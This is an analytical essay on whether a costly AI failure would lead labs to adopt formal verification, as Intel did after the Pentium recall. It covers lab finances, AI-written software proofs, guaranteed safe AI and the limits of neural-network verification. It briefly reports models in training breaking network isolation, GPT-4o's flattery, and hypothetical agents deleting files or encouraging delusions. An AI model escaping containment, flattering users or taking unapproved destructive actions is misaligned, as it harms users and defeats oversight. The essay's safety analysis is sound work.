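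OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new and complex behaviour. Its published guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents, but neither they nor the measures it announced in August commit it to formal verification. But a few months is a short time to judge by, since Intel took about three years after the recall to verify a complete floating-point unit.

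## Would a failure like the Pentium recall move AI labs to proof?

A failure as costly as the Pentium recall would probably lead AI labs to prove more about the ordinary software around their models, such as the programs that keep a model isolated. It would be much less likely to lead to proofs about the models' behaviour, because nobody can yet specify most of that behaviour precisely enough to prove it. Proving ordinary software correct now takes so little effort that Anthropic has started doing it without being prompted by such a failure.

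### How large an equivalent loss would be

Intel's revenue in 1994 was $11,521 million, according to *Exhibit 13*, the company's accounts for that year. The $475 million charge was 4.1 percent of a year's sales, or about 15 days' worth. Anthropic is the easiest lab to compare because it published its finances in October 2026, ahead of a planned stock market listing. Its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A charge of 4.1 percent of that would be about $3.3 billion.

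| | Intel, 1994 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $11.5 billion | $81 billion (run rate) |
| Loss equal to 4.1 percent of revenue | $475 million | $3.3 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments | $2.4 billion | $122 billion |
| Loss as a share of that cash | 20% | 2.7% |
| Operating result | $3.4 billion profit for the year | $567 million loss in the third quarter |

A failure would have to cost Anthropic about $24 billion to use up the same share of its cash as the recall did of Intel's, based on the cash figure in Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). But Anthropic needs much of that cash for existing commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with $70 billion due before September 2027. Anthropic also has no operating profit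 to absorb a loss.

The run rate may overstate the company's size. Annualizing third-quarter revenue of $17 billion instead would make the equivalent loss $2.8 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, notes a warning in the filing that growth may slow sharply.

The size of the loss doesn't explain Intel's reaction. Intel's net income was $2,288 million in 1994, only $7 million less than the year before. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the charge was far higher than analysts had expected but "very sustainable" for a company growing so fast. In its 1994 annual report, Intel called the episode a "strategic turning point" because the PC had become a consumer product and many buyers expected more than computer users had in the past.

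By the same measure, Anthropic has already had a much heavier loss. Its $1.5 billion copyright settlement in September 2025 came at the end of a quarter in which its revenue was $1.4 billion. The settlement equaled about 27 percent of a year's revenue at that rate, more than six times the share Intel lost, yet it did little to change how Anthropic checks Claude. A year later Anthropic's quarterly revenue was 12 times as high, so an alarming loss for a fast-growing lab can soon become small relative to its revenue.

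A serious malfunction could cost a lab more through lost customers than through compensation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They averaged 5 percent each, so losing one for a year could cost Anthropic more than a charge as large, relative to revenue, as Intel's for the Pentium recall.

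### The conditions of 1994

Several conditions made proof a reasonable choice when Intel's managers looked for a way to prevent another division flaw. Few of these conditions hold for an AI model, but more hold for the software around it.

| Condition in 1994 | AI model | Ordinary software around it |
|---|---|---|
| An exact specification, the IEEE arithmetic standard | Missing for most behaviour | Available for many parts |
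| A small, self-contained part | No | Often |
| Proof methods almost ready | No, for large models | Yes |
| A fault anyone could reproduce | Sometimes | Usually |
| No repair in the field | No, if the lab runs the model | No, but a repair may come too late |
| The maker bore the cost | Partly | Partly |

The missing specification is the most serious obstacle. The IEEE standard determines every bit of a quotient, so engineers can't reasonably disagree about whether a chip got it right. OpenAI's Model Spec is written in ordinary language and leaves room for judgement. To prove that its model never helps anyone break into a computer, for example, a lab would need a mathematical definition of "helps". That definition would have to separate a thief's request to test a password system from the owner's, though the two may be worded identically.

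A model also lacks a part like the Pentium's division table, which engineers could check separately from the rest of the chip. Its answers depend on billions of numbers set by training, and no known subset of them is responsible for honesty or caution. The software around a model does have separate parts, which may include one program that reads uploaded files and another that decides which network connections to allow.

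Pentium owners could all type the same formula and get the same wrong answer. Language models' output is usually partly random, so the same prompt may produce a shocking answer once and a harmless one the next time, which makes it easier for a lab to treat the shocking answer as an exception. The flattery in GPT-4o was common enough for many users to notice, but OpenAI could quickly restore the older model. A model whose weights people have downloaded is more like a Pentium because the lab cannot withdraw it, but the lab has no obligation to replace it.

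Being able to fix bugs quickly is a weaker reason to forgo proof for software than it was for processors. A patch doesn't recover stolen data, and attackers can strike before users install it. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that cheap proof could end the race to patch each new vulnerability. Galois sells formal verification, but the argument is reasonable now that AI has made vulnerabilities easier to find.

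The chip companies' experience suggests that a lab wouldn't need all six conditions. IBM and Arm adopted proof without a recall, and Intel later extended it to parts of its processors that it could have repaired with microcode. But every successful proof needed a clear statement of what to prove and a tool that could handle the design. The cost-related conditions had more influence on when companies started and which circuits they chose.

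When the losses from failure are hard to see, the case for formal analysis can be weaker, as it was in supercomputing. In *Report of the HPC Correctness Summit* (2017), Gopalakrishnan, Hovland and colleagues write that all major chipmakers adopted formal analysis of floating-point hardware after the Pentium flaw. They wanted the same for scientific software but advised caution, partly because such software had no "obvious failure cost model". A software fault mostly uses up scientists' time, which is harder to see in a budget than the millions of dollars a chip respin costs.

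In one of their examples, a program ran on two kinds of processor that rounded the same division differently. One side sent 63 messages and the other waited for only 62, so the program froze, and the developers needed days to find out why. In another, a scientist spent months on a program that froze only when it ran as 524,288 parallel processes. AI labs also run very large parallel computations, and a fault that wastes a week of training may likewise never be recorded as a separate loss.

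### How cheap proof of software has become

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced that Claude had proved properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains the project by saying that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in ordinary software, so the standard defences are no longer enough. Anthropic was responding to a danger it expected, partly from models like its own, rather than to a loss it had suffered.

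The project avoided writing new specifications by reusing existing tests. All the libraries were in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs "fuzz tests", which feed a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into properties. A property holds if, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Similarly, equivalence checking spread through the chip industry because the RTL already served as the specification.

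An input of almost 64 megabytes contains over 500 million bits, so each proof covers more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs. Claude wrote the proofs, and the small core of the Rocq proof checker verified them. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that writing such proofs is an ideal job for a language model, because the checker rejects any false step.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion, so the two figures may cover different things. Even the lower figure is far more than the roughly one million lines of specifications and proofs that Intel had built up by 2016. The work took a few weeks and exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow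 in libexpat, a widely used XML parsing library.

These proofs cover only programs compiled for RISC-V processors, while most servers use x86 or Arm chips, which need different machine code. They also assume that a program does one thing at a time and that Linux matches its mathematical model. Claude had to patch some of the libraries first, and it couldn't prove every property it tried. A library that never crashes can still return wrong answers, but OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that at least one program, the zlib compression code in Linux, follows the published standard.

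Other evidence points to a similar fall in the human work a proof takes. Category Labs, a blockchain software company, spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving that every accepted transaction can pay its fees. The company has not measured this, but it now guesses that AI agents could do more than 95 percent of such a proof, which would leave about a day of human work.

Anthropic has also used formal methods on its own products. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked a model to write a formal description of the company's toolkit for building AI agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding them doesn't show the remaining code is correct.

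This makes the case for a Pentium-like effect stronger than it was a few years ago. Intel needed about three years after the recall to verify a complete floating-point unit. A lab that traced an expensive breach to a faulty library could now try to prove the corrected version sound within weeks, before managers lost interest.

### What guaranteed safe AI would prove

Some researchers think proof could cover an AI system's behavior as well as the software around it. The best-known proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and others. It requires a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines what must not happen, and a verifier that provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can be absolute or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

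Suppose an AI controls the water in a 100-litre tank. The safety specification is that the tank never overflows. The world model says that if the tank holds *h* litres and the AI adds *u*, a drain removes at least 1 litre in the same minute, so the tank then holds at most *h* + *u* − 1. A simple program checks each action and allows it only if

*h* + *u* − 1 ≤ 100.

When the tank holds 98 litres, the AI may add up to 3. If the tank starts within its limit, every permitted action keeps it there, so by induction it never overflows. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI chooses *u*, so it holds even if the AI is a neural network that nobody understands, or one that is trying to cause a flood.

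Now suppose the drain is blocked. The program still allows 3 litres at 98, and the tank overflows at 101. The proof contains no mistake, but it relied on a wrong world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes this kind of objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone now has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend the time working out directly which threats to worry about. A reply by a supporter of the approach, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, ranks this talk among the two most substantive critiques.

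The 2024 proposal already addresses part of this objection. It doesn't require a world model to be complete, but the model should, where possible, allow for more than is likely to happen. In the tank example, the model could assume that the drain may remove nothing. The AI could then add at most 2 litres when the tank already holds 98, which would make the tank safer but slightly less useful. This works well when engineers can list the main things that might go wrong. It is much harder for a general assistant that writes emails, because a useful world model would have to predict how people react to them.

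Spectre is probably the best hardware example in support of the critics, because it exploited timing that the specifications had left out. An AI system that looks for weaknesses would have even more reason to search for whatever the world model omits.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, thinks the danger from such systems is a reason to demand more proof. In *Provably Safe AI*, he argues that trying to stop a superintelligent adversary isn't enough. He and Steve Omohundro want systems in which the laws of physics make certain harms impossible, and he expects AI to transform formal verification. Physical laws would be a firmer basis for proof than a description of human behaviour, but someone would still have to show that the actual machines match their description, including the wiring and who has keys to the building.

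The answer depends on the system. A lab could probably define safe behaviour for a valve, a payment limit or a network connection, and then prove that a program blocks anything else. The critics' argument is much stronger for open-ended conversation, where most of the difficulty is in deciding what the program should block.

### Why proofs about neural networks stay small

A lab might also try to prove something about the network itself. Researchers have done this for small networks, usually for a property called local robustness. For example, they might prove that a network still recognises one picture of a stop sign if each pixel changes by no more than 1 percent. The proof covers a vast number of slightly altered pictures, but not a different photograph of the same sign.

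A tiny network shows why such proofs become difficult. It has one input, *x*, between −1 and 1, and two units. Each unit outputs its input if positive, and 0 otherwise. The first unit receives *x*, the second receives −*x*, and the network adds their outputs. One of the outputs is always 0, so the sum is never more than 1.

A fast checker calculates the range of each unit separately. Since either unit can reach 1, it gives 2 as the upper limit of their sum, which is valid but too loose to prove the real limit. To get a tighter limit, the checker has to treat positive and negative values of *x* as separate cases. If 300 units could each be on or off, there could be up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Good checkers rule out many combinations at once, but the difficulty still grows quickly with the size of the network.

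According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, the most advanced verification results apply only to networks orders of magnitude smaller than leading models, and only to limited properties such as local robustness. This is a secondary source and may be out of date, since the field moves fast. Still, nobody appears to have published a proof of any broad behavioural property of a leading language model.

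Faster computers and AI-written proofs would help, but they wouldn't remove a more basic difference between neural networks and chips. Proofs of the Pentium's division method relied on the 8/3 limit, which the designers knew because it is part of the method. Training gives a neural network no comparable rule that people can read off, and each new round of training can change any of the network's numbers. A lab might therefore have to start its proofs again for every model, whereas Intel could adapt old proofs to new chips.

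Local robustness is also a poor fit for language. A slight change to a picture rarely changes what it shows, but adding "not" to a request can reverse its meaning, and the model's answer should then change too.

### Whether a warning shot would be enough

Writers on AI safety use "warning shot" for a failure that causes real harm but leaves people able to prevent something worse. Optimists hope such an event would persuade companies and governments where arguments had failed. Sceptics expect people to forget it, blame a single company or fix only the immediate cause.

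Both sides rely heavily on comparisons with other industries because there are few AI disasters to study. After the drug thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of babies, the US Congress tightened its drug laws in 1962, requiring makers to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe. This example supports the optimists, since the change went well beyond the original problem.

Chip failures give each side some support. People soon forgot the 386 multiplication errors, and the F00F hang led to no known change in verification. The division flaw's effects lasted more than twenty years, but at first they were mostly confined to floating-point arithmetic. If AI labs react similarly, a costly failure could lead to lasting improvement in the area where it occurred but leave equally dangerous weaknesses elsewhere.

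The labs' incentives also depend on how much of the harm they pay for. Suppose a failure has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cause $10 billion of harm. Preventing it is worth up to $100 million a year to society. If the lab expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, preventing it is worth only up to $10 million a year to the lab. Intel paid to replace the faulty Pentiums, but when an AI system breaks into another company's computers or gives someone dangerous advice, other people bear much of the harm.

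Liability could close this gap by making labs pay for more of the harm. Anthropic's copyright settlement shows that courts can impose losses larger than Intel's, relative to a company's size. But liability comes after the damage, and a lab may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe. With insurance, managers would see the risk as a yearly bill before anything went wrong. Insurers would need to estimate that risk, however, and they have little experience with failures of advanced AI.

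None of this would necessarily favour proof. An insurer might offer a discount for a proved file-reading library, because memory errors are a familiar cause of breaches. But it would have no obvious reason to prefer a proof of a narrow property of a model over a good test record. Regulators could require proof directly, but the pledges that six companies made to the White House in 2026 call for auditors and internal controls instead.

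Pressure could also come from inside a company. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns that employees, many of whom joined for its safety mission, may leave if they think it isn't living up to its values. Investors will have less influence, since the co-founders are to keep 50.1 percent of the votes.

### Proof or more tests

A lab that responds to an expensive failure with more testing, however good, is not following Intel's path to proof. If a model passes *n* independent random tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. To show that fewer than one answer in a billion is dangerous, a lab would need about 3 billion tests without a failure. Even that result would apply only to requests like those in the tests, and attackers look for unusual ones.

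Tests are still the sensible response to many problems. For example, a lab can measure a model's flattery, reduce it and accept that some will remain. After a costly failure, a lab's choice between tests and proof would probably depend on whether it could state exactly what had gone wrong, as in these hypothetical cases.

| Failure | Rule that a lab could state exactly | Most likely response |
|---|---|---|
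| A damaged file lets an attacker run code on the lab's servers | No input causes a memory error | A patch, then possibly a proof of the library |
| A model in training reaches the internet through a badly written network rule | No permitted route leads outside | More barriers, possibly an automatic proof about the rules |
| An agent misreads a request and deletes a customer's files | No deletion without the customer's approval | A permission check that the lab could prove, and tests for misreading |
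| A model encourages a user's delusions | None | More tests, changes to training, closer monitoring |

In the case of the deleted files, the lab could prove that the agent always asks before deleting anything, but not that it understands the request or describes the deletion honestly.

OpenAI's two isolation failures in 2026 are the closest real test, and they count against the idea that labs will choose proof whenever they can. The rule that a model in training cannot reach the internet is fairly exact, and models broke it twice within three months, yet OpenAI announced no formal proof. Speed may have been one reason, because OpenAI could add another barrier sooner than it could build a mathematical model of its whole network. That mathematical model would also have to include every device and service that might carry a connection, and engineers could leave out the one that later failed.
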